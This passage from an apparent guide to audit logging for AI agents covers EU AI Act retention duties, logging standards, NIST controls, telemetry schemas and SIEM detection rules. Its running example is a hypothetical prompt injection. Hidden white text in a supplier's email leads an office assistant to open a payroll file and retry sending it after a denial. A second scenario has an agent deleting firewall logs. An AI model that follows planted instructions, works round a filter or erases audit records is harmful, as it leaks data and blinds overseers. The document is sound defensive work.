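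This four-field list applies only to certain high-risk systems, but BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished company guide, presents it as the minimum for high-risk systems in general. A company that followed the guide would look for a "reference database" in an AI hiring agent that may not have one, and might overlook the events that matter for that agent.

#### Six months of logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate automatically, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Each must keep only the logs under its control. If Corrin rented a hiring agent from a vendor that stored all the logs, the duty would fall mainly on the vendor. It would fall on Corrin if the logs went to Corrin's own storage.

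In both cases, the retention period must suit the system's intended purpose and last at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A longer period may be necessary where harm takes longer to appear. For example, an applicant who learns a year later that an agent rejected her may need a record that the company could have deleted after six months.

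Corrin's 90-day limit could be too short for such a system. A prompt from 15 September 2026 would be deleted on 14 December, three months before the minimum retention period ended. This would break the law if the prompt text is part of the automatically generated log, but Article 12 is unclear on this point. It is safer to decide how to treat prompt text before the system goes live and to document the reasons.

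The duty to keep logs under Article 26(6) also depends on the system producing them. A deployer that turned logging off would have no logs to keep, but it would probably breach a separate duty to follow the provider's instructions for use if those instructions mention logging.

#### The dates after the 2026 amendment

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready.

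| Systems | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit went on the market, so a vendor that sold one copy of a hiring agent in November 2027 could still sell the same model in 2029 without meeting the logging rules, if its design had not changed. Public authorities do not get this open-ended exemption.

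It is unclear how the exemption applies to agents, because vendors replace language models and rewrite system prompts every few months, and the regulation contains no test for whether such a change is significant. A vendor that relies on the exemption will need a dated version history to show that the design has not changed, even though the logging rules do not apply to it.

Corrin makes tools, so another part of the amendment could affect it. The amendment moves machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act, including Article 12, does not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, including ones that reflect Article 19, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For other products in Annex I, the Commission can limit Articles 12 and 19 where product law already gives equal protection. That power does not cover Article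 26, so deployers would still have to keep logs.

### Two standards that are not yet finished

The Act leaves most technical detail to standards. A company that follows a standard can gain a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This applies only once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal.

Two standards on AI logging are in preparation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are developing ISO/IEC 24970. According to the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), it covers common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model for logging events in AI systems, and companies should use it with a risk management system. The European standards bodies are developing prEN 18229-1. According to CEN's *AI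 trustworthiness framework*, it covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for logging, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical content, and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects that content to the EU AI Act. A company will probably need both, because prEN 18229-1 cites ISO/IEC 24970 as a source of requirements.

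| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Final draft by June 2026, when ISO listed it as "under publication" | Open for comment since 28 May 2026 |
| Expected European publication | June 2027, according to a listing from January 2026 | 30 May 2027 |
| Presumption of conformity | No | No |

It is unclear whether ISO has published its AI logging standard since June. In early September, the European standards site StandICT still listed ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* as a final draft. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, refers to a 2026 edition but describes the German version as planned.

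Publication by ISO alone would not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the EU would still have to cite a European version. The Serbian standards body, ISS, marks cited standards as "harmonized", and its *Artificial intelligence* (2025) did not have that mark in June 2026. CEN's listing labels prEN 18229-1 "Not Harmonized". If a vendor claims that its logs comply with the AI Act because they meet these standards, a buyer should ask which version the vendor used and where the EU cited that version.

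If prEN 18229-1 appears on 30 May 2027, companies will have about six months before the rules for Annex III take effect, and the citation may take up some of that time.

The drafts can still change, so Corrin should not build its records around individual clauses, but two ideas in CEN's draft are already useful. The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from the automatic logs, enough of the system's functioning to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. It also counts an expected change that does not happen as an event, so under that definition a system could log a missing heartbeat.

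According to the introduction to the ISO/IEC draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and the relevance of events changes over time. A company that fixed its list of events before launch and never reviewed it would be ignoring this problem. A standard may also leave logs from different products incompatible. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, reports that the international draft does not impose a fixed schema.

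### Audit records under US federal rules

NIST's catalogue of controls, Special Publication 800-53, is much older than AI agents. Its control AU-3 requires each audit record to include the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any individuals, subjects, objects or entities associated with it.

The email that carried Corrin's payroll file away shows how much room this leaves:

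| AU-3 element | A minimal entry | What Nair would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Email sent | The request that led to it |
| When | 16:33:42 | The earlier denial |
| Where | Mail server | The agent's session |
| Source | svc-assist | The running copy of the agent |
| Outcome | Success | Whether a person approved it |
| Identities | svc-assist, the recipient and the file | Marta Lind and Owen Pryce |

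An auditor could reasonably object that Lind and Pryce are also "associated" with the event. A company that wants their names in every record should require this in its own policy instead of relying on the auditor to insist.

One enhancement in the catalogue, AU-3(1), lets an organisation define additional content for its audit records. In its commentary, NIST suggests including the access rules that the system applied and the individual identities behind a group account, both of which Corrin lacked. Another enhancement, AU-3(3), limits personal information in audit records to elements that the organisation has identified in a privacy risk assessment. An organisation can use these two enhancements to justify adding Lind's name and leaving out the salaries that the agent read.

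In August 2025 NIST proposed a set of *overlays* for AI, including one for single agents and another for groups of agents. An overlay selects existing controls and adapts them to a particular kind of system. The agent overlays could make AU-3's general terms more specific by naming fields such as the delegation chain or the tool's version. The proposal is a concept paper, so an auditor cannot test a company against it.

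In August 2021 the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-21-31, which set four maturity levels for event logging at US federal agencies and required them to keep most kinds of log for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cold storage. The memorandum predates agents like Corrin's and does not list prompts, retrieved passages or model versions as a separate category. The budget office can replace it without new legislation, so a supplier should confirm which rules are in force before signing a federal contract.

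#### Finance and health

Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act require banks, insurers and other financial institutions that are subject to EU rules on internal governance to keep AI logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. A bank with a high-risk credit-scoring system may therefore have to keep its logs for longer than the Act's six-month minimum if its financial records have a longer retention period.

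The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic health information. HIPAA does not mention AI agents, but the requirement covers an agent that reads patients' files because it works in such a system. A hospital that stored every tool call but never examined the records would meet only part of the requirement. The rule does not specify which fields an audit log must contain.

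#### Retention periods compared

| Rule | Who has to keep records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Six months |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Six months |
| Memorandum M-21-31 | US federal agencies | 12 months active, then 18 months cold, for most logs |
| NIST control AU-11 | Organisations that adopt the control | A period that the organisation sets |
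| HIPAA Security Rule | Organisations that handle electronic health information | Six years for required documentation; people disagree about whether this includes raw logs |

None of these retention periods distinguishes prompt text from metadata, so Corrin has to decide how long to keep prompt text under each rule it is subject to.

### The six agencies' advice

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published in May 2026, is the most detailed official advice on agents, but it is not binding. It recommends monitoring all of an agent's operations, not only its inputs and outputs, including user prompts, tool calls, memory interactions, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. It also says logs should record which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved, with the results in a form that people can read.

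This advice covers much more of Corrin's incident than AU-3 or Article 12. A company that followed it would have logged the white text from Delmar's email, because that text was part of the information retrieved. The agencies also want alerts when an agent's stated intentions differ from its behaviour. Such an alert might have caught an assistant that claimed to be summarising an email while it opened a payroll file.

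The agencies are stricter about access to the logs. They say that agents should run in isolated environments without write access to the logs, and that a person should review and approve any request to delete logs or audit records before it is carried out. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch on all machines and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because it has broad write access to the file system and nothing checks whether this user is allowed to order a deletion.

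The ban on write access makes sense only if "agent" means the model and the tools it can direct, including any code the model writes and runs. The harness must still be able to add entries.

The rule on deletion needs a similar interpretation. If a person had to approve every routine deletion, Corrin's 90-day limit would produce requests each morning, and someone would soon start approving them without reading them. It would be more practical for a person to approve the retention schedule once and review each change to it. Any deletion outside the schedule would need a person's approval, including one that an agent requested as part of a larger task.

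The agencies also admit that comprehensive logs are hard to use. Long reasoning chains and large amounts of context make the logs very big, and the data is often repetitive, loosely structured or of no use for oversight. They recommend "storage-efficient logging methods" that preserve critical information, but do not name a method, explain how to recognise critical information in advance or set a retention period. A company could follow this advice and still have a log that nobody can search in time.

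Their broadest recommendation is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to sensitive data. Following it would have prevented Corrin's incident without any log. Few companies that have already connected an assistant to their finance folder will welcome this advice, but removing the access is easier than recording everything the agent does with it.

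### Record fields and their sources

The table below shows whether four sources cover the fields a company needs to investigate a case like Corrin's. *Explicit* means that the source names the field or an equivalent. *Implied* means that a broader term covers the field, or that the source's purpose would be hard to achieve without it. *Absent* means that neither applies. The implied entries are judgements that a regulator or auditor could disagree with. The column for remote biometric identification shows only what Article 12(3) adds to the general duty. The table omits ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 because their requirements are not final.

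The row for the approval screen matters most for Corrin, because a company could satisfy all four sources and still not know that Pryce's phone had failed to show him the earlier denial.

| Record field | AI Act, Article 12 in general | Article 12(3), remote biometric identification | NIST AU-3 | Six-agency guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the event | Implied | Explicit | Explicit | Implied |
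| Human requester | Absent | Absent | Implied | Implied |
| Agent or account that acted | Implied | Absent | Explicit | Implied |
| Delegation chain | Absent | Absent | Absent | Explicit |
| Model and system prompt version | Implied | Absent | Absent | Implied |
| Prompt or other input | Absent | Explicit, for matches only | Absent | Explicit |
| Retrieved sources | Absent | Explicit, as the reference database | Implied | Explicit |
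| Memory entries used | Absent | Absent | Absent | Explicit |
| Tool call or other action | Implied | Implied | Explicit | Explicit |
| Arguments and target | Absent | Absent | Implied | Implied |
| Result | Implied | Implied | Explicit | Explicit |
| Policy decision and rule | Absent | Absent | Absent; suggested under AU-3(1) | Implied |
| Person who approved or verified | Absent | Explicit | Implied | Implied |
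| What the approval screen displayed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

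## Common schemas and the path into a SIEM

The laws and guidance that apply to Corrin do not specify field names, so every product uses its own. Before Priya Nair can search several products' records together, her SIEM has to translate them into a common schema, a step called normalisation.

Say three of Corrin's programs call the same model on Tuesday afternoon. The company website runs on Drupal, a widely used system for building websites. An invoice program uses old OpenTelemetry field names, and the assistant uses the current ones.

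| Fact | Website | Invoice program | Assistant | Common name in Microsoft's schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | provider | gen_ai.system | gen_ai.provider.name | ModelProviderName |
| Model requested | model | gen_ai.request.model | gen_ai.request.model | ModelName |
| Amount of text read, in tokens | Part of token_usage | gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens | gen_ai.usage.input_tokens | InputTokensUsed |

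The website's field names come from Drupal's *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions*, and the OpenTelemetry names come from *Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's list of fields. Before translation, a search for gen_ai.provider.name would find only the assistant's call, and Nair could not tell from the results that two calls were missing. After translation, a search for ModelProviderName finds all three.

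### From the program to the search index

The record of the second attempt to send the payroll file goes through six steps before Nair can search for it, and each step can lose some of its information.

1. *Export*: the harness sends the record out. The content of tool calls is optional in OpenTelemetry's format, as OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains, so under the default settings the recipient's address may never leave the harness.
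2. *Collection*: a forwarder passes the record on. A full queue can drop it, and a size limit can cut off its end.
3. *Parsing*: software splits the record into fields. OpenTelemetry lets a program write a tool's arguments as one long text value if its tracing software cannot hold structured data. Unless the parser unpacks that text, "accounts@delmer.example" reaches the SIEM but not a field that a rule can compare.
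4. *Mapping*: the software renames the fields. Microsoft's schema has one field for the model's name, so the mapping has to choose between the model requested and the model that answered. Evidence of fallback routing disappears here.
5. *Enrichment*: the SIEM adds facts from other systems, such as Marta Lind's department or the date on which somebody registered delmer.example. These facts change, so each one needs the date of the lookup and a field of its own, separate from what the harness reported.
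6. *Indexing*: the SIEM stores the record in a form that it can search quickly. It may index only some fields, or reject a record because a field that used to contain a number now contains text.

If Corrin keeps the original records in a separate repository, it can fix parsing, mapping and indexing mistakes by reprocessing those records. But it cannot recover anything the harness never exported, so the export settings deserve more care than the mapping when time is short.

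### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions are naming rules for the fields in traces and other telemetry, and are separate from OTLP, the project's transport protocol. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means. Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway that exports such data.

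The conventions give each kind of step its own span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating and invoking an agent, and others cover model calls, tool executions and retrievals. Lind's request could produce this trace:

```text
invoke_agent office-assistant
  chat larch                 16:31:05
  execute_tool read_email    16:31:07
  chat larch                 16:31:10
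  execute_tool open_file     16:31:12
  chat larch                 16:31:16
  execute_tool send_email    16:31:18  may be absent: the tool never ran
  chat larch                 16:31:23
  execute_tool send_email    16:33:42
  chat larch                 16:33:44
```

Every span contains the trace's identifier, its own identifier and its parent's. Here all nine indented spans have the agent's invocation as their parent, so the trace records the order of the steps but not that the model call at 16:31:10 produced the request to open the payroll file. The tool call's identifier can link the request to that model call, because it may appear in both the tool's span and the model's output. But recording the output is also optional, and without it Nair has to rely on the order of the steps.

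The trace also ends at any component that doesn't pass on the trace identifier. The conventions include rules for passing it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools. Corrin would have to arrange for the identifier to pass through the mail gateway and the service where Owen Pryce approved the message.

Several requests in one conversation usually produce several traces, which the gen_ai.conversation.id field can link. The OpenTelemetry convention requires this field only when the identifier is available. Honeycomb, an observability platform, needs it on every span to group a conversation, so it may display only part of a trace that follows the convention.

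A retrieval span can hold the search query and a list of documents, each with an identifier and a relevance score. It has no standard field for the document's version, the passage or the trust level. Delmar's email might not appear in a retrieval span, because the assistant fetched it through an ordinary mail tool. The white text would then be somewhere in the result of that tool call, which is optional to record.

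#### Whether the conventions are stable

Reports from 2026 conflict on whether the OpenTelemetry conventions are stable. Business Tech Navigator says that the OpenTelemetry group responsible for them has released a stable specification, and other coverage dates the release to June. OpenObserve, a vendor, says the conventions for chat and embeddings are mature but those for agents are still in development.

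The project's own pages don't support a June release. In April, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* listed the whole set's status as "Development". The project then moved the conventions to their own repository, which in June listed no releases and had "TODO" in place of the schema's permanent address. Wang checked again on 21 August and found the same status and no release. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice that now replaces the old page, gives the new location but mentions no stable version.

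Somebody most likely mistook the move for a release. It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and think the fields were dropped, because the old repository marks its copies as deprecated. Wang explains that they are marked this way only because they have moved. A company that needs a stable version, for example for a contract, should check the repository's list of releases on the day it signs.

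Meanwhile, the logs will contain both old and new field names. The project says existing instrumentation should keep using the names from version 1.36.0 or earlier by default, and switch only when an administrator sets an environment variable to "gen_ai_latest_experimental". That value selects the newest version the installed software supports, so a routine software update could rename fields at Corrin even if nobody changes the setting.

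### Schemas made for security teams

OpenTelemetry serves mainly engineers. Security products have schemas of their own, and four of them now have some provision for AI.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) sorts security events into classes, such as API Activity. A profile is a group of fields that can be added to several classes. In lmodel's *Class*, which reproduces OCSF in a modelling language, the AI operation profile has only two top-level fields. One describes the model, and the other describes the communication, including the protocol, roles and session. The profile applies to API activity, database activity and processes.

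The Agent Observability Standard (AOS) comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* maps agents' actions to OCSF's API Activity class and gives three sample events. They show how much freedom remains within one standard:

- The session's identifier is in a different place in each sample.
- The field for the user contains the agent, with the type "AI Agent", and none of the samples names the human requester.
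- A tool call, a tool execution and a handover to another agent all have the type number 600301. A rule that uses the number cannot distinguish them.
- The agent's version, the model and the tool's arguments are under "unmapped", OCSF's place for data that does not fit the schema.

Any SIEM that reads OCSF could store these events, but a rule written for another product's "unmapped" fields wouldn't match them. The samples also don't use the AI operation profile, which would provide a standard place to record at least the model.

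Microsoft has an Agent Event schema for Sentinel, its SIEM. Version 0.1.0, documented in May 2026, has fields for the user, the source and target agents, the model, token counts and the tool. It has no dedicated fields for the version of the prompt, the retrieved source or the policy decision, so a company should check for a later version before it builds its own. Almost all the AI fields are optional, so a record without Lind, the model or the tool would be valid.

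The schema also leaves the event type as free text, because agents can do too many different things for a fixed list to cover. One product might write "tool_call" and another "ExecuteTool" in the same normalised field, so Corrin has to standardise the values as well.

Google Security Operations, Google's SIEM, represents an AI system as an object inside a larger event. Google Cloud's *Ai* lists six fields for that object: an identifier, a session, a type, a display name, the software it runs, and its owners. Nair would welcome the owners field, since the other three schemas lack one. In Google's example, an agent that triages alerts uses the alert's identifier as its session, so joining the session field to Lind's conversation would produce meaningless results.

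### The complete record of the supplier's email

Corrin should write a separate entry for each step as it happens. When Nair opens the alert, her software can assemble the entries into one record:

```json
{
  "schema": "corrin-audit/3", "trace": "6c0d...", "session": "s-20931",
  "requester": "marta.lind", "credential": "svc-assist/key-7",
  "agent": {"id": "office-assistant", "version": "5.2", "copy": 14,
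            "owner": "head-of-office-systems"},
  "delegation": ["marta.lind", "office-assistant"],
  "model": {"requested": "larch", "answered": "larch-2026-08-20"},
  "system_prompt": {"template": "v41", "sha256": "9c1e..."},
  "tool_definitions": {"version": "v17", "sha256": "52ab..."},
  "memory_entries": [],
  "passages": [
    {"id": "p-1", "document": "msg-7742", "version": "sha256:e07d...",
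     "characters": "0-611", "trust": "external", "visible_to_reader": true},
    {"id": "p-2", "document": "msg-7742", "version": "sha256:e07d...",
     "characters": "612-1040", "trust": "external", "visible_to_reader": false}
  ],
  "calls": [
    {"id": "call-1", "time": "2026-09-15T16:31:07Z", "tool": "read_email",
     "target": "msg-7742", "decision": "allow", "enforcement": "released"},
    {"id": "call-2", "time": "2026-09-15T16:31:12Z", "tool": "open_file",
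     "target": "payroll-september.xlsx", "decision": "allow",
     "rule": "finance-folder", "enforcement": "released"},
    {"id": "call-3", "time": "2026-09-15T16:31:18Z", "tool": "send_email",
     "to": "dp-office@webmail.example", "attachment_sha256": "7be4...",
     "decision": "deny", "rule": "webmail-attachments", "policy": 58,
     "enforcement": "blocked"},
    {"id": "call-4", "time": "2026-09-15T16:31:25Z", "tool": "send_email",
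     "to": "accounts@delmer.example", "attachment_sha256": "7be4...",
     "previous_attempt": "call-3", "changed": ["to"],
     "decision": "hold", "rule": "new-recipient-attachments", "policy": 58,
     "approval": {"id": "ev-907", "by": "owen.pryce",
                  "screen_opened": "2026-09-15T16:33:34Z",
                  "time": "2026-09-15T16:33:40Z",
                  "shown": ["recipient", "file name"]},
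     "enforcement": "released", "result": "accepted",
     "confirmed_by": "mail-gateway/gw-5530"}
  ],
  "content": {"step_2_input": "store/in-88213", "step_2_output": "store/out-88213"},
  "integrity": {"writer": "office-assistant/copy-14",
                "last_sequence": 4126, "last_hash": "a70b..."}
}
```

The next table maps the main fields to the schemas. "None" means the schema has no dedicated place for that field. The OpenTelemetry column covers only the generative AI fields, and the Google column covers only the AI object, since other parts of an event can hold ordinary details such as a user's name.

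| Field in Corrin's record | OpenTelemetry | OWASP's samples in OCSF | Microsoft, version 0.1.0 | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | None | None | ActorUsername | None |
| Agent | gen_ai.agent.id | actor.user.uid | SrcAgentId | productObjectId |
| Agent's version | gen_ai.agent.version | Under "unmapped" | None | software |
| Owner | None | None | None | owners |
| Session | gen_ai.conversation.id | actor.session.uid, or under "unmapped" | EventSessionId | sessionId |
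| Model requested | gen_ai.request.model | Under "unmapped" | ModelName | software |
| Model that answered | gen_ai.response.model | None | None | None |
| System prompt's version | None | None | None | None |
| Retrieved document | gen_ai.retrieval.documents | None | None | None |
| Passage and trust level | None | None | None | None |
| Tool | gen_ai.tool.name | api.operation, or under "unmapped" | ToolName | None |
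| Tool's arguments | gen_ai.tool.call.arguments | Under "unmapped" | None | None |
| Policy decision and rule | None | None | None | None |
| Approval and what the screen displayed | None | None | None | None |
| Result | gen_ai.tool.call.result | status and api.response | EventOriginalResultDetails | None |
| Sequence number and hash | None | None | None | None |

Most of the gaps are in the fields needed to explain Corrin's incident. Microsoft's schema and OWASP's samples both include a field for the model's stated reasoning, which is the least reliable evidence in the record, but neither has one for the rule that denied the first email.

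Corrin can put the missing fields under its own prefix, such as "corrin.policy.rule", in OCSF's "unmapped" section or Microsoft's "AdditionalFields". Wang advises keeping the standard fields alongside these additions so that general tools still work. Putting a policy decision in an existing field that seems similar would be a mistake. For example, OpenTelemetry has a field for evaluation results with values such as "pass" and "fail", but it is meant for scoring a response's quality. If it also held policy decisions, "fail" could mean either a blocked email or a poor summary.

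So many entries in the table are "None" that no single schema can serve as Corrin's master copy. Corrin should keep its own record as the original and translate it for each platform. If it changed its SIEM, it would need a new mapping but would lose no evidence.

### What the large providers export

Some of the records Nair needs come from outside Corrin's software, and their contents depend on the provider. Microsoft's audit log for Copilot is more useful than AWS's CloudTrail for a case like Corrin's, because one entry can contain the user, the agent and the files. CloudTrail is better for finding out who used a stolen credential. Both logs omit the text of prompts from these entries, as does Google Cloud's recommended setup, so Corrin needs a second export to get it.

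Delay, retention and access to content may depend on the licence, and a provider can change them. Before buying a service, Corrin should ask for a real event exported under the licence it intends to buy and compare the event with the complete record. Corrin's hourly test of the logging path can also measure the delay.

Matching a provider's record to Corrin's own requires a shared identifier. OpenTelemetry recommends recording gen_ai.response.id, the identifier of the model's response, and Microsoft's schema has EventResponseId for the same purpose. If the provider's export contains that identifier too, Nair can join the two records without comparing timestamps.

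### Duplicate, late and shortened records

A forwarder that gets no confirmation usually sends a record again, although the first copy may have arrived. A rule that raises an alert after three denials could then fire after two. The SIEM can discard the copy if each event has a unique identifier, but Microsoft's schema recommends one without requiring it. Without an identifier, the SIEM has to compare the contents of events and might discard a real second attempt with the same arguments.

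Records of the same action from different systems are not duplicates. The harness, the filter and the mail gateway each log the email addressed to delmer.example, and Nair needs all three records because they confirm each other. The records should share the tool call's identifier but have separate event identifiers.

Changing field names can also cause double counting. Drupal's developers plan to write the OpenTelemetry names alongside their old ones, in both metrics and traces. Existing searches will keep working during the change, but a chart that adds the old and new token counters together would report twice the real usage.

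A scheduled rule can miss records that arrive late. Suppose the SIEM runs Corrin's rule every hour on events from the previous hour, and the gateway's record of the delivery at 16:33 arrives at 17:10. The run at 17:00 finds a denied email but no successful one. The run at 18:00 examines events from 17:00 onwards and finds neither. If each run looked back three hours, the run at 18:00 would find both, and the SIEM would only have to suppress repeated alerts about the same pair.

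The choice of timestamp also matters. Microsoft's schema requires fields for an event's start and end times, but its standard filters select records by a different field, TimeGenerated. Corrin should find out whether each of its sources fills that field with the time the event happened or the time the record arrived.

OpenTelemetry allows programs to shorten the messages they record. If Corrin kept only the first 600 characters of each message, the log would contain Delmar's visible text but none of the attacker's instructions, which begin at character 612. The record should state each message's original length and whether the software shortened it. Cutting a long JSON value in the middle also removes its closing bracket, so a parser may reject all of it, including the recipient at the beginning.

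### When a renamed field silences an alert

A rule that searches for a field that no longer exists often returns no matches and no error, so the security team sees the same empty results as when there is no matching activity.

OpenTelemetry has changed enough names to cause practical problems for field mappings. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the generative AI conventions in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name. It also changed values, such as the one for xAI, which went from "xai" to "x_ai". A mapping that updated only the field's name would still miss every call to xAI.

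Structural changes can have the same effect. According to Greptime, the project reworked how it records chat history because separate events for each message were too numerous in long conversations and hard to query. A rule that counted those events would find fewer or none after the update. The old field for the prompt's text, gen_ai.prompt, has no direct replacement.

Suppose Corrin has a rule that raises an alert when gen_ai.system contains a provider not on its approved list. After the update, the field is empty. In many query languages, a comparison with an empty field is neither true nor false, so the rule would no longer raise an alert, even for calls to unapproved providers.

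Developers who rename fields sometimes warn their users. A proposed change to a package from Traceloop, which makes instrumentation for AI applications, includes a warning to update any queries, alerts and processors that filter on the renamed fields. But the person who installs the update may never see the security team's rules.

Automatic checks help with part of this. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents write instrumentation, engineers review the plan and the code, and a tool called Weaver checks the resulting telemetry against the conventions. Such a check can find a misspelt or missing field, but it would not protect Corrin's rule, because a correctly renamed field conforms to the new conventions.

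Corrin therefore needs checks at the receiving end. It can measure how often each important field has a value. If the provider's name is present in 99% of Monday's records and 2% of Tuesday's, something has changed, even if the number of records is normal. During a transition, the mapping can accept both names and convert "xai" and "x_ai" to one value. Every record should also include its schema version, a field Microsoft makes mandatory.

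The most direct test is to send a copy of the supplier-email records, with invented salaries and new timestamps, through the whole path after every update to the harness, the forwarder or the mapping. If the expected alert does not appear within the hour, Corrin knows that the path is broken.

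## Detecting and investigating incidents from AI records

Once the records reach the SIEM, Corrin needs rules that pick out the few Priya Nair should investigate. Her alert on Wednesday came from a rule that detects a denied attachment followed by a successful one. That rule would have missed an attacker who tried the lookalike address first, because the filter wouldn't have denied anything.

### Four ways to detect an attack

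A *fixed rule* matches a single event, such as the assistant opening a file of passwords. Fixed rules are easy to write and explain, but this one raises a false alarm when an administrator asks the assistant to update that file, and it misses passwords saved in a file with an unrelated name.

A *sequence rule* matches several events in a given order, even if each is harmless alone. For example, one could match when an outside email enters the model's input and the agent then opens a payroll file and sends it out. The rule fails to match if the steps are recorded in different traces or if one record is late or missing.

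A *behavioural baseline* compares activity with what is normal for a person, agent or account. Suppose Marta Lind's requests had never led to a payroll file before Tuesday. A baseline for each requester would have flagged the file access at 16:31:12, but one for svc-assist would not have, because payroll staff use that account every day. Baselines raise false alarms when somebody changes jobs, and they are little use for a new agent. If an attack is under way while the software learns what is normal, the attack becomes part of the baseline.

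In *model-based review*, a second language model reads the trace and checks whether the steps fit the request. It can flag an agent that opens a payroll file while summarising a supplier's email, even if no rule covers this case. However, the attacker's text may also steer the reviewing model, its verdict can vary between runs, and it may wrongly accept the agent's own explanation.

Elastic, which sells a SIEM, has published rules of all four kinds.

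| Method | Fields it needs | Elastic rule of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Agent, tool, target | GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files |
| Sequence rule | Trace, order of events, trust level, sensitivity label, recipient | GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity |
| Behavioural baseline | Requester or credential, resource, and weeks of earlier records | AWS IAM Long-Term Access Key First Seen from Source IP |
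| Model-based review | Request, passages, tool calls with arguments, policy decisions | LLM-Based Attack Chain Triage by Host |

The table lists the fields Corrin would need for its own examples. Elastic's rules mostly use records from computers and cloud services, which do not show that an outside email entered a model's input, so Corrin would have to write its own check for that.

Security teams label their detection rules with techniques from two catalogues maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit. ATT&CK lists what attackers do to computer systems in general, and ATLAS lists attacks that involve AI. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Elastic matched the intrusion to eight ATT&CK entries and only three from ATLAS: AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010), its subdivision for data (AML.T0010.002), and Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055). Most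 of the intrusion therefore resembled an ordinary one, and existing rules could apply to it.

At Corrin, the password-file rule would fall under Unsecured Credentials, and the sequence rule under ATLAS's entry for prompt injection. The baseline is a closer match for Valid Accounts (T1078) in ATT&CK. These labels help a team find techniques it has no rule for, but they don't show how well a rule works.

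Elastic considers alerts based on sequences of events easier to evade than alerts on single outcomes, such as a process collecting credentials or contacting an unusual destination. It advises keeping the single-outcome alerts on even when the process belongs to an approved agent. This is sound advice for credentials, because an office assistant should rarely open them. For payroll files, however, a single-outcome alert would go off every time the payroll staff did their work, so Corrin needs to use the sequence as well.

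### A sequence rule for the supplier's email

The rule below uses fields that Corrin already records, plus the payroll file's sensitivity label from the file store.

```text
RULE  outside-text-then-sensitive-data-out, version 1

WITHIN one trace, in this order:
  A  a passage with trust "external" enters the model's input
  B  a tool opens a file labelled "confidential" or "restricted"
  C  the agent proposes to send data to a recipient outside Corrin

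ALERT, medium severity:  when C is proposed, whatever the filter decides
ALERT, high severity:    when the target system confirms C

SHOW  requester, agent, passage, file, recipient, policy decisions
```

In Tuesday's trace, the email entered the model's input at 16:31:10, the agent opened the payroll file at 16:31:12, and it proposed the first message at 16:31:18. A SIEM that checked the rule continuously could have raised the medium alert within seconds, more than two minutes before Owen Pryce approved the second message. An hourly check would have found the same match after the file had been sent.

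The rule does not require the attachment to be the file from step B, because a rule that compared hashes would miss the case where the agent pasted the salaries into the body of the message. A matching hash is better used to raise the severity.

The attack could also span more than one trace. If Delmar's email had planted an instruction in the assistant's memory on Monday, Tuesday's trace might contain no outside text. Corrin can cover this case by giving each memory entry the trust level of the passage it came from, so that loading the entry counts as step A.

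A match can still be innocent. A payroll officer might ask the assistant to read a message from the company's payroll bureau and send back the September file, which would satisfy all three conditions. Nair can tell the two cases apart by using records that the agent did not write.

| Record | Supports an attack | Points to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The requester has no right to payroll files | The requester runs payroll and may send the file |
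| Network | The gateway delivered the message to a domain that somebody registered last week | The recipient has received a payroll file every month for years |
| File | The file store's hash for the payroll file matches the attachment | The attachment is an empty template |

A bounced message would rule out data loss but not the attack, because the white text would still be in Delmar's email and might reach another employee's assistant. A valid sign-in by Lind shows only that she made the request, which nobody disputes, and does not point to her as the attacker.

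### Why most alerts can be false

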